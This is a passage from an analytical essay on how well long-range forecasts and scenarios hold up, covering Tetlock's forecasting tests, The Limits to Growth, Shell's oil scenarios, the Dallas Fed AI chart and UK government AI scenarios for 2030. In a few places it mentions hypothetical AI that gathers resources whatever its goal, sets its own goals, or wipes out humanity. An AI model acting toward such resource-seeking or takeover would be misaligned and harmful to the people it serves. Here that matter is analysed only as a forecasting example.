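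The article makes this point more precise with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. A spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Her prediction of the next move is the same for both players, but she should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move she thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, she should suspect that it is better than the moves she had considered.

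This shows that people can know something about minds greater than their own. However, the spectator knows three things about chess that she might not know about the future of AI.

Predicting that a superhuman AI will succeed describes no particular future unless we know its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* offers a partial answer. Someone who found an alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables could infer that it moved energy around efficiently, without knowing what the energy was for. Similarly, one might predict that a very capable AI would gather energy and materials whatever its final goal. This prediction reaches beyond Vinge's limit, but it leaves open whether any people survive to use the energy, which may be the difference between posthumanity and extinction on Bostrom's graph.

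She also knows the rules. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Yudkowsky points out that a novice can't imagine everything a top chess program might do, but does know that it won't knock the board over. Outside a game, nobody has a complete list of possible actions.

Finally, she knows that one player is much stronger. If two equally strong programs play each other, she can't predict the moves or the winner. A world in which several governments and companies own comparable AI systems would be more like that game. The chess reply therefore works best for a single dominant system whose goal people know.

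### Physics, incentives and "if"

Physics limits what any mind can predict. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After twelve bounces it has grown about 244 million times (5¹²), enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, so even a superhuman AI couldn't predict the thirteenth bounce. It might still be able to control the ball, for example by fitting a rail to the table to send it wherever the AI liked.

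Other physical limits, such as the speed of light, are firmer. No AI on Earth can get a reply from a star ten light years away in under twenty years. But limits like this rule out few of the futures people disagree about, since extinction, a long plateau and the settlement of other stars are all consistent with the laws of physics.

Incentives support narrower predictions. Vinge argues that every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. This implies that automation will keep advancing, but not how soon, and it assumes that rivals can't enforce an agreement to stop. A cheap way of detecting secret AI projects could change that, but Popper thought nobody could predict whether such a thing will be invented. Incentives are also a better guide to the behavior of people, whose wants are fairly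 well known, than to that of AI systems whose goals might be unfamiliar.

Popper's argument applies least to conditional predictions. He saw no obstacle to testing economic theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. For example, an economist might predict, without knowing how the AI will work, that employers will hire fewer clerks if AI can do a clerk's work for less than a clerk's wage. But Popper's point doesn't guarantee that the condition will be met, or that the link between wages and hiring will still hold after fifty years of other inventions. Far more surprises could invalidate a conditional forecast about 2300 than one about 2030.

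### How accuracy has fallen with distance

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how well people forecast ten or more years ahead, but he could learn very little from past forecasts. Most forecasters had given no probabilities, and many had been too vague to check. For example, forecasters in 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. By contrast, a 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, within about 5% of the actual figure. Popper's argument suggests one reason for the difference, which is that a forecaster can define population exactly in advance but would find it hard to define an invention that nobody has made.

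Muehlhauser also commissioned a new review, which aimed to cover at least 400 forecasts, but he warns against drawing major conclusions from it. The notes to his article for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy explain why. In 1975 somebody forecast which antennas three deep-space stations would have in 1985. The reviewers marked this as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

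The psychologist Philip Tetlock has collected better evidence. His 2005 book is the usual source for the claim that expert accuracy declines toward chance about five years out. Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had assumed. On one of Tetlock's measures, experts predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead and about 13% at longer range, usually three to five years. The short-range forecasts were already poor, so accuracy could not have fallen much further.

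The longest test is in Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate rows give every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that did change. No forecaster could have known that share beforehand.

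| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The errors in every row grow with the time span of the forecast, partly because more countries change in 25 years than in five. Comparing them with the base-rate forecast's error is therefore more useful. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists had half the error of the base-rate forecast. On borders, both groups had only about an eighth less error than the base rate, and the specialists did no better than the other group.

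So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they can claim little more than this. They chose slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a fair chance, and only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. The test also has little bearing on Popper's argument, because by 1988 people had known how to build a nuclear bomb for more than forty years.

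Their results for nuclear war show that a single rare event can reverse a ranking of forecasters. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave an average probability of 11% to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. Extinction or a permanent dictatorship would be a rare event of the same kind.

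Tetlock and colleagues also extended their curves beyond 25 years. After a little over 50 years, the forecasters would do no better on borders than someone who answered 50% every time, while the nuclear specialists would still do better than that after 100. But answering 50% is a very low standard for rare events. Someone who had answered "no change" to every nuclear question would have scored 0.12 at 25 years, which is better than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

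The newest evidence on AI itself covers only about three years. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risks in 2022, with 169 participants. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given the advances that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. These averages leave out advances that forecasters expected but that didn't happen, so they can't show how well calibrated either group was. Still, the forecasts were directly about the growth of knowledge, and the advances surprised both groups within three years.

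More of the tournament's questions will resolve by 2030, the last year in Vinge's window. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists what the institute hopes to learn from them, including whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about humanity's long-term risks.

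## Two older scenario sets checked against events: The Limits to Growth and Shell

Two well-known scenario sets from the early 1970s can now be checked against about 50 years of events, twice the length of Tetlock's longest test of forecasters. One is *The Limits to Growth*, a book of computer runs about population, industry and the environment up to 2100. The other is the set of oil scenarios that Shell's planners wrote shortly before the 1973 price shock.

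### How World3 works

The Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, officials and businesspeople, asked a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study what might limit economic growth. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented the results. The team's computer model, later known as World3, tracks five main quantities: population, capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution.

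Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more goods, some of which are used to build new factories. Two other loops slow growth as people die and machines wear out. About a hundred causal links connect the parts of the model. Industry supplies farms with tractors and fertiliser, for example, but it also uses up minerals and causes pollution, which shortens lives and reduces harvests. Some effects take decades. Rising incomes lead people to want fewer children, but perhaps only after a generation or two.

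In the book's best-known run, most of the decline comes from the growing share of capital needed to extract resources. Turner explains in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008) that extraction takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half the resources are gone. The share then climbs steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter of the resources remain.

As a simplified example, suppose there are 100 units of capital, of which 5 extract resources and 95 produce 30 units of goods a year. A third of the goods, 10 units, becomes new capital, while 7 units of old capital wear out, so capital grows by 3% a year. If extraction needs 60 units of capital instead, the other 40 produce only 12.6 units of goods. A third of that, 4.2 units, is less than the 7 that wear out, so capital shrinks by nearly 3% a year.

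In its "standard run", *The Limits to Growth* assumed that the world would go on working as it had between 1900 and 1970. Industry grows until resources become too expensive to extract, then collapses. Farms and hospitals depend on industrial goods, so food and health care decline too. Population keeps rising for a while because of delays in the model, then falls as more people die.

Finding more resources doesn't help much in the model. *The Limits to Growth* assumed that the world had a 250-year supply in 1970 at that year's rate of use. If use grows by 4% a year, the supply lasts only about 60 years, and doubling it adds about 16 years. In the run with doubled resources, industry grows larger and pollution causes the collapse. Adding recycling, pollution control, better harvests and birth control in another run only delays the decline. The model avoids a decline only when people also choose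 smaller families and limit industrial output.

### Why the graphs have no vertical scales

Meadows and colleagues plotted eight quantities on each graph, each on its own scale, but deliberately left out the scales and made the time axis a little vague. They wanted readers to notice whether a curve levelled off, oscillated or collapsed, and to ignore the exact values, which they knew only approximately. They compared this to throwing a ball in the air. Anyone can predict that it will rise, slow down and fall, but predicting where it will land takes much more information.

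The graphs therefore look like Bostrom's stylised curves, but a computer calculated them, and anyone with the equations can reproduce them. According to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader, industrial output and food per person both peak in 2015 in the standard run, and pollution peaks in 2035 at 11 times its 1970s level. Leaving out the scales discouraged readers from relying on such numbers but also made the run harder to prove wrong.

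The Limits to Growth does make one fairly firm prediction. It calls the exact timing of events "not meaningful", but says that without major changes, growth in population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century", or by about 2072. Critics often replaced this prediction with one that was much easier to refute. Turner found newspapers, textbooks and even a United Nations report claiming that the book had predicted collapse by 2000, when all its runs showed growth continuing in that year.

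### Three checks against data

Turner compared three of the original runs with data for 1970 to 2000. He had to find real measurements for the model's broad categories. For services, which in World3 means health and education, he used literacy and electricity consumption. For pollution he used the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1900, and for resources he used estimates of fossil fuels. He scaled most of the data to agree with the model in 1970, so he was mainly testing the changes after that year.

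The standard run fitted best. In 2000 its figure for food per person was within about 5% of the real one, and its figures for industrial output and pollution were within about 15%. The run with many new technologies did much worse, overstating services by 35% or 80%, depending on the measure. However, that run assumed the world would recycle 75% of its materials from 1975, which never happened. Its poor fit is partly evidence that people did not adopt the policies, and is weaker evidence of whether World3 is a good model.

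Turner argues that a serious flaw in one part of World3 would spread to the others and spoil the fit, so the good fit is some evidence for the model. But in his own results, birth and death rates both differed from the standard run, and population still came out almost exactly right because the errors cancelled out.

Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used a newer version of World3 and ten variables, including human welfare and humanity's ecological footprint. She added the run with doubled resources. For each variable she identified the run closest to the data, counting ties for every run involved. The technology run was closest for seven variables, doubled resources for six, the standard run for four and the stabilised world for three. No run met her standard for two of the variables.

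These differences are small. Herrington points out that several of the curves hardly separate before 2020, and that another year of data could change some of the results. Her two best-fitting runs also end quite differently, one in a collapse caused by pollution and the other in a moderate decline.

In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) used a computer to find the values for 35 of the model's parameters that best matched about fifty years of data. This reduced the overall error by 18% compared with the standard run. In the new run, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

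Some of the new settings are hard to believe. The delay before pollution takes effect rises from 20 years to more than 110. The share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75% to 102%, which would mean more workers than people of working age. The fit also became worse for food and human welfare. Letting a computer adjust 35 settings will usually improve the overall fit, but a better fit alone can't show that the new settings are right.

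| Check | Data | Closest runs | What happens next in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | 1970–2000 | Standard run | Collapse, mainly from resource depletion |
| Herrington | Mostly from 1990 to between 2015 and 2020 | New technologies; doubled resources | Moderate decline; collapse from pollution |
| Nebel and colleagues | About the last 50 years | Their recalibrated run | Collapse from resource depletion |

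Industrial growth was slowing when Nebel and colleagues published their study, but they could not yet see a turning point in the data. They did find recent falls in measures of education and human development, but these came around the time of the Covid-19 pandemic, the kind of short-term shock that World3 can't reproduce. *A New Calculation of Global Trends* (Warm, 2026), a guest blog post, concludes that world industry appears to be at its peak. It uses motor vehicles to represent the whole economy, and one industry is limited evidence for that conclusion. No worldwide collapse has occurred as of December 2026, nearly three years into the period that Nebel and colleagues gave.

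### Why a good fit before the peak says little about the peak

In the example with 100 units of capital, growth continues at 3% a year as long as extraction needs only 5 units. A second version of World3, in which extraction never needs more than that however scarce resources become, would produce the same curves as the original until nearly half the resources were gone. After that, the rising amount of capital needed for extraction would bring down industry only in the original.

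By Turner's estimates, between 76% and 91% of the resources remained in 2000, so his data fit the version with the collapse and the version without it equally well. The pollution data have the same problem. In World3, pollution at 40 times the 1970 level shortens lives by 10%, but Turner's measure had reached only 2.7 times the 1970 level by 2000. The steep parts of these relationships cause the collapse, and the world had not yet reached them.

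The main economic objection to the book concerns these parts. Herrington reports the economist Robert Solow's argument that scarcity raises prices, which leads people to find substitutes. She replies that prices often leave out the real costs, and cites subsidies for fossil fuels worth 6.4% of world output. Measuring how much extra capital mines need as their ores get poorer would be more useful than comparing curves for 1970 to 2000, which can't settle the dispute. Turner accepts that full confirmation would require either the collapse itself or good reasons to trust the model's thresholds beforehand.

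Other critics showed that small changes to World3's parameters can greatly alter a run. Turner later repeated some of these changes and found that the simulated collapse still happened. This is reassuring about the model's behaviour but is weaker evidence about the world, because all the runs use the same basic equations.

Nebel and colleagues consider the links between variables in World3 valid only while the curves are rising, since people would reorganise their economies during a collapse. The model could therefore correctly project an end to growth and still be wrong about how far population would fall afterwards. AI scenarios that include a sudden acceleration, such as *AI 2027*, raise a similar difficulty, because events can match the early chapters without showing that the acceleration will come.

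### How Shell's planners built their scenarios

In 1965 Shell introduced a planning system that forecast its business six years ahead. Longer-range studies then suggested that oil would stop being plentiful and that sellers would gain power over buyers. Shell began to experiment with scenarios under the planners Ted Newland and Pierre Wack. Harvard Business Review (2013) describes Wack as a former magazine editor interested in Eastern philosophy who had headed planning at Shell's French company.

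Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes the early failures. His team in France built four scenarios from two factors that were both important and hard to predict. Natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and the government might or might not loosen its control of the oil market. The scenarios led only to obvious and conflicting advice. In 1971 the planners presented four worldwide scenarios to Shell's top managers, who already knew that demand might be high or low and could not see what to do with the scenarios.

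The planners made progress by separating uncertainties from what Wack called predetermined elements. These are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet appeared. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people can expect a flood at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares several days later, because the water is already on its way down the river.

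To find the equivalent for oil, the planners studied each large consumer and producer. American gas production had stopped growing, new nuclear plants were not arriving fast enough, and Japanese demand for oil was rising by about 20% a year. Most of the extra oil would have to come from the Middle East. Saudi Arabia had the reserves, but it would earn more than it could usefully spend if it produced as much as oil companies wanted. Indonesia could have spent the money but lacked the reserves. No country had both ample reserves and enough use for the money, so those with the most oil would do better by leaving some of it in the ground.

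Shell's planners concluded that a large rise in the oil price was predetermined, but they did not know when it would come, how large it would be or how governments would respond. Popper's objection applies less strongly to this sort of prediction, because the planners relied mostly on oilfields, budgets and power plants that already existed.

"Predetermined" is still too strong a word, since a dam built upstream could stop the flood from reaching Benares. Wack's team named two developments that could delay the rise in oil prices: the discovery of reserves as large as the Middle East's in a country happy to sell the oil, or the seizure of oil-producing countries by their customers. The team ruled out both, probably with good reason, but its forecast was conditional on neither happening.

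In September 1972 the planners presented six scenarios in two groups. In the first group, an oil shortage arrives in 1975, and private companies solve it, governments solve it, or nobody does. In the second group, the world has enough oil. The planners did not believe these scenarios, but wrote them to show managers what the managers would have to believe to carry on as before.

They called one of these the "three miracles" scenario. The first miracle was that explorers would find enough oil in every region at once. Shell's experts gave each region a 30% chance, so even with three independent regions, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3³, or under 3%. The second was that producing countries would gladly use up their reserves to suit their customers. The third was that no war or accident would interrupt supplies, although there would be no spare capacity to make up for any loss.

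### What Shell's managers did differently

War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, and the price of oil rose sharply. Shell is usually said to have been ready. Shell (2013), a company booklet about forty years of its scenarios, describes its decision makers as "mentally prepared for the worst". The business magazine strategy+business credits the scenarios with alerting Shell's directors to the crises of 1973 and 1979, the price collapse of 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union.

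Wack's account is more modest. The 1972 scenarios put the shortage in 1975, about two years too late. In the months after the presentations, no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on the scenarios. Wack called this a shock and decided that accurate scenarios would achieve little unless managers changed how they thought about the oil business.

His team's next set, in 1973, treated a disruption as the expected case. It also included two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon. Converting a refinery might, for example, gain $300 million if the disruption comes soon and lose $60 million if it comes 15 years late. The conversion is then worthwhile if the chance of an early disruption is above one in six, so a manager can decide without knowing the year it will come.

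Refining is the most concrete example of a changed decision. According to Economics Online's *The 1973 Oil Crisis and Shell's Scenario Planning*, Shell's refinery coordinator, Jan Choufoer, used the scenarios to argue for more equipment that turns heavy fuels into light ones. Power stations can replace heavy fuel oil with coal or gas, but cars still need petrol, so demand for light fuels would fall less if oil became expensive. Shell reportedly profited greatly from this policy, but the article's short account can't show whether Choufoer would have won the argument without the scenarios.

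People outside Shell also saw the crisis coming. The historian Madureira (2014) credits Wack and Newland, but also the American diplomat James Akins, with guessing what lay ahead, and concludes that their predictions "almost succeeded". Akins did not work for Shell, so careful study of the oil market may have mattered more than the scenario method. The method may still have helped Shell's planners persuade colleagues who did not want to hear the conclusion. Shell also warned the main oil-importing countries, but the method did not persuade their governments, and Wack's team came to expect that they would react only after the event.

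The later record gives another reason for caution. Jefferson (2022), reviewing fifty years of Shell's scenarios, writes that they included a shift towards nuclear power and coal in 1971 and the use of solar energy from 1974. Yet Shell remained mainly an oil and gas company. Its managers may have had good commercial reasons, but they could consider a future for decades without acting on it.

The long list of crises that Shell is supposed to have foreseen is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that writes several scenarios every few years will often have one that resembles what happened. Judging the record would also require the scenarios that did not match events, and the decisions that managers based on them. Researchers have since run experiments on whether scenarios change people's judgement, but these cannot show how Shell would have fared in the 1973 oil crisis with only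 forecasts.

### Matching the data and improving a decision

The standard run of *The Limits to Growth* matched the data well for thirty years, but governments did not adopt the changes the book recommended. Shell's planners got the date wrong, but their work may still have given the company better refineries.

Curves and decisions also need different evidence. The important test of a curve is whether it turns when the assumptions behind it imply that it should. A good result is not enough to show that a decision was sound, because the manager may have been lucky. Equally, if the oil shock had come in 1988, converting the refineries in 1973 might have lost money and still been a sensible precaution. The best evidence for Shell's scenarios would be a record of what each division planned to build before the 1972 presentations and what it planned afterwards.

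## The Dallas Fed chart with lines for abundance and extinction

A chart that spread widely in 2025 and 2026 places freehand lines on a scale of years and dollars, whereas Meadows and colleagues published calculated curves without scales. The chart comes from *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, which Wynne and Derr published in June 2025 for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the twelve regional banks of the US central bank. It shows US gross domestic product (GDP) per person as a single line from 1870 to 2024, which then splits into four lines that run to 2050.

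### Data, arithmetic and drawing

| Part of the chart | What it depicts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 to 2024 | US GDP per person, growing by about 1.9% a year | Data |
| Orange line | The same growth continues | Arithmetic |
| Green line | AI adds a little to growth for ten years | Arithmetic, using a low estimate from the bank Goldman Sachs |
| Red line, "Singularity: Benign" | Machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends | Drawn by hand |
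| Purple line, "Singularity: Extinction" | Machines overtake people, turn malevolent and wipe them out | Drawn by hand |

Wynne and Derr give no rule for the red and purple lines. They call both "hypothetical" and see little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either.

Drawing the lines also forced Wynne and Derr to choose a year. They write only that machines might overtake people at some point in the near future, but on the chart the lines leave the trend just after 2027, according to the political scientist Richey in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*. Wynne and Derr give no argument for that year.

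The height of the red line is just as arbitrary. Huxiu's *达拉斯联储AI预测图引争议* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the chart, describes it as heading for $500,000 per person. From about $70,000 in 2024, reaching that level by 2050 would take growth of nearly 8% a year, and reaching it by 2035 would take nearly 20%. "Scarcity is solved" could describe either of these very different economies.

### The modest line

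Wynne and Derr consider it more reasonable that AI might add 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. If GDP per person starts at $70,000 and grows by 1.9% a year, it reaches about $114,000 in 2050. Ten years of growth at 2.2% instead of 1.9% would raise that figure by 3% ((1.022/1.019)¹⁰ ≈ 1.03), or about $3,400 per person, which matches their description of the gain as "a few thousand dollars".

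The gain stays at 3% after the decade ends, because both lines then grow at the same rate. The decade's start date doesn't affect the 2050 figure, as long as the decade is over by then. This helps Wynne and Derr, who start the boost straight away, whereas Goldman Sachs had estimated the effect over ten years "following widespread business adoption", a phrase the economist Cunningham (2025) quotes in *Forecasts of AI growth extended*.

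Wynne and Derr report Goldman's full range as 0.3 to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.5. The table shows what each figure would mean, along with the 0.2 points that some press accounts imply.

| Extra growth for ten years | Gain in 2050 | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 2% | $2,300 |
| 0.3 points (Goldman's lowest) | 3% | $3,400 |
| 1.5 points (Goldman's median) | 16% | $18,000 |
| 3.0 points (Goldman's highest) | 34% | $38,000 |

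The press accounts disagree with the article about this line. Thornhill's Financial Times column, *Who's right about AI*, reports growth of 2.1% for ten years, and Richey describes an uptick of 0.2%. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* gives both versions in one sentence, as a rise from 1.9% to 2.1% and a boost of 0.3 points, although a 0.3-point boost would raise growth from 1.9% to 2.2%.

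Most likely, the chart's label gives 2.1% while the text gives 0.3 points, and writers who worked from the chart copied the label. Rounding doesn't explain the discrepancy, because a trend that rounds to 1.9% is at least 1.85%, and adding 0.3 makes at least 2.15%, which rounds to 2.2%. A revision doesn't seem to explain it either. The Dallas Fed revised the article on 10 November 2025, but its note lists only three added references. Productivity and GDP per person can grow at different rates if people work fewer hours, but Wynne and Derr mention no such adjustment. Moneywise's own estimate of the gain, about $2,900 per person, falls between the gains the two figures imply, so it doesn't show which is right.

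The answer matters little because either gain would be very hard to detect. US productivity has grown by about 2.4% a year over the past three years, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). That 0.9-point increase is three times the boost on the green line, but it began before most companies had adopted AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by Federal Reserve Board staff, concludes that AI's effect on overall productivity appears small so far. If productivity growth can rise that much mostly for reasons other than AI, a few years of data can't distinguish the green line from the orange one.

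### Four lines without probabilities

The chart gives no probabilities, so a reader who sees only the chart has no reason to take one line more seriously than another. If the red line ends at $500,000 and the purple one at zero, someone who gave all four lines equal weight would expect about $183,000 per person in 2050. Someone who gave each extreme 1% and split the rest evenly between the other two would expect about $119,000. Both averages are poor guides because both count human extinction as merely a year without income.

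Wynne and Derr rank the chart's lines in their text, but readers can easily miss the ranking. The article's official abstract (Derr and Wynne 2025) offers two possibilities, that AI enhances the familiar gains in productivity or that it drastically alters the economy in a short time. It omits their view that there is little evidence for drastic change.

The gap between the lines is also misleading. The green line uses Goldman's lowest figure, and the next line above it is the singularity. Goldman's median would put GDP per person at about $132,000 in 2050, and its highest figure at about $153,000. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they still consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for economic growth over the next 10 to 15 years than anything above 10%. The chart has no line for growth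 of 4–5%, which would be an extraordinary boom.

The chart also has no line for a future in which AI disappoints. Moneywise reports that Jim Reid, an economist at Deutsche Bank, suggested a "damp squib" scenario, in which the AI bubble deflates and productivity barely rises. The orange line is closest to this scenario, but it shows steady growth and no crash.

### What the axes do

The choice of vertical axis affects how large each future looks. On a chart ten centimetres tall, with a linear axis from zero to $500,000, present income would be 1.4 centimetres above the bottom. Extinction would be a drop of 1.4 centimetres and abundance a climb of 8.6, so everyone dying would look like a much smaller event than everyone getting rich.

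A logarithmic axis avoids this, but it has no zero. The extinction line would run off the bottom of the page, and the size of the drop would depend only on where the axis ended. A logarithmic axis would still help readers distinguish a singularity from a boom, since a line on it bends upward only when the growth rate is rising.

The green line's $3,400 gain would take up about 0.7 millimetres on the ordinary axis and about 0.4 millimetres on a logarithmic one running from $1,000 to $1 million. The future that Wynne and Derr find most reasonable would therefore be hard to distinguish from no effect on either axis.

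GDP per person is a strange way to measure extinction because it can rise as people die. At $70,000 per person, about 340 million Americans produce roughly $24 trillion. If half of them died while machines kept total output the same, GDP per person would double to $140,000. With a million survivors it would be about $24 million, and it would keep rising until the last person died. It would then be undefined, whether or not the machines kept producing, because output would be divided by a population of zero.

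For the purple line to fall to zero as drawn, production would have to collapse faster than the population. That could happen if, for example, the machines shut down the power grid and people starved later, but Wynne and Derr don't describe extinction happening this way. A graph of population would fall to zero however extinction happened.

The red line has a milder form of the same problem. Huxiu points out that GDP counts transactions, so it can fall when a nearly free answer from ChatGPT replaces an expensive encyclopedia. A world without scarcity might have many such goods. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* looks for early signs of such a change in real data. It includes productivity growth that standard accounts miss, but warns that regular estimates of this growth are hard to find.

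The chart may also separate its two extreme lines too early. The journalist Yglesias (2026) observes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people who fear extinction from AI and people who expect abundance both predict a transformative boom first. Those who fear extinction have mostly advised him to bet on rising share prices. If they are right about the boom, the purple extinction line should climb alongside the red abundance line before it falls. A reader who trusted the chart might then take a boom in 2030 as a sign that humanity was on the benign path, even though a boom would be equally likely on either path.

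### Borrowed authority or an honest range

Richey mainly objects that the extreme lines don't come from any model, regression or spreadsheet. He calls them "stories with axes" and thinks they gain credibility from the 150 years of real data on the same graph and from the Federal Reserve's name above it. He doesn't object to the orange and green lines.

Some of the coverage bears him out. In *AI's productivity gains are years away* (Fortune, 2026), Rogelberg describes the chart as "data" showing three outcomes, including human extinction. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* describes the Dallas Fed article as modelling what a singularity would do to GDP, and jokes that the chart may be the greatest in the history of economics. AIgazine's *Fed Charts AI's Economic Impact Through 2050* argues that the Fed doesn't publish speculative fiction, so the lines must signal a serious threat.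 Thornhill reports Wynne and Derr's doubts about the extremes, but he too writes of a central bank modelling extinction, and he calls the green line their "central forecast". They wrote only that it "might be" more reasonable, and they took its figure from the bottom of Goldman's range.

All of these articles make the mistake that Richey feared, though they are only a handful and not a survey of readers. They also attribute the lines to the Dallas Fed, although its article carries the usual disclaimer that the views are the authors' alone.

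Richey goes too far when he treats the chart as a sign that the Fed has adopted Silicon Valley's beliefs. Wynne and Derr drew the extreme scenarios in order to set them aside, and Richey leaves out the sentence in which they decline to give those scenarios much weight.

The best defence of the chart is that people who study AI disagree this much. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found published forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth ranging from 0.1% to 30%. Moneywise cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. A chart with only the orange and green lines would hide this disagreement. Huxiu mocks the chart but defends it on these grounds, as an honest admission that the old economic guides no longer work and nobody has written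 new ones.

This justifies including the extremes but not the way the chart presents them. An honest picture of the range of opinion would include the middle and show how many people hold each view. AI Frontiers plots US GDP under published estimates, so readers can trace each line to its source. Steep lines don't have to be drawn freehand either, since Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) calculate even their most extreme growth scenario from a model.

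The Federal Reserve's leaders have since been more careful in how they label scenarios. In November 2026 its chairman, Kevin Warsh, described three possible futures for an economy with AI. He presented them as illustrative scenarios, not forecasts, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). In one, faster growth benefits both workers and owners. In another, growth is fast but unemployment rises. In the third, which resembles Reid's damp squib, returns on AI investment disappoint, share prices fall and the economy slows (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). Fed staff are now evaluating such scenarios, which also include attacks on critical infrastructure, according to the headline of Pringle (2026), *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*. A central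 bank can prepare for any of these, but it can't use interest rates to address extinction.

### Labels for a stylised graph

People shared the Dallas chart as an image, often without the paragraphs that qualified it, so the important labels belong on the picture itself. A stylised graph needs at least these:

- Which parts are data, which are calculated and which are drawn. RAND sets a good example in a study of AI and economic growth by calling its two imagined worlds "stylized boundary scenarios", even though it calculates the gap between them.
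- The rule behind every calculated line, such as "1.9% a year, plus 0.3 points for the first ten years". One printed rule would have prevented the confusion over 2.1%.
- A probability for each line, or a plain statement that the author gives none. If the author thinks some lines much less likely than others, the ranking should be on the graph.
- Whether the dates and heights of the drawn lines mean anything. If 2027 and $500,000 are only there because the line had to go somewhere, the label should tell readers to ignore them.
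- The units and the type of scale, and the point at which the measure stops making sense. A line for GDP per person should end before the last person does, with the word "extinction" written beside it.

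## Government scenario sets for 2030: the United Kingdom and the OECD

Two public bodies have built sets of AI scenarios using a stated method. Unlike the Dallas chart, these sets include futures between modest growth and the extremes. The United Kingdom's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), the office of the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote one set in 2023 and another in 2026. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, published four trajectories in February 2026. All of these scenarios end in 2030, and events have already made some of them out of date.

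### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The 2023 method appears in GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). Officials prepared the set quickly for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and published it in April 2025. They started with 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both important to the outcome and hard to predict. They then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each one in 2030:

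- Capability: AI only answers requests under human supervision, or it is an early form of AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself.
- Access: a few large technology companies control the best systems, or start-ups and open-source developers have them too.
- Safety: safety methods fall behind the technology, or they keep pace with it.
- Use: AI plays a small part in daily life and business, or a large one.
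- Global cooperation: governments take their rules in different directions, or they align them and share resources.

Five factors with two extreme outcomes each make 2⁵ = 32 possible scenarios. To find the ones that make no sense, GO-Science used morphological analysis, which breaks a problem into factors, lists the possible outcomes of each, and checks the outcomes of different factors against each other in pairs. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so there are 40 checks. One check is whether AI could be very unsafe and still be in use everywhere. If it couldn't, that would rule out 8 of the 32 scenarios, because the other three factors can combine in 2³ = 8 ways.

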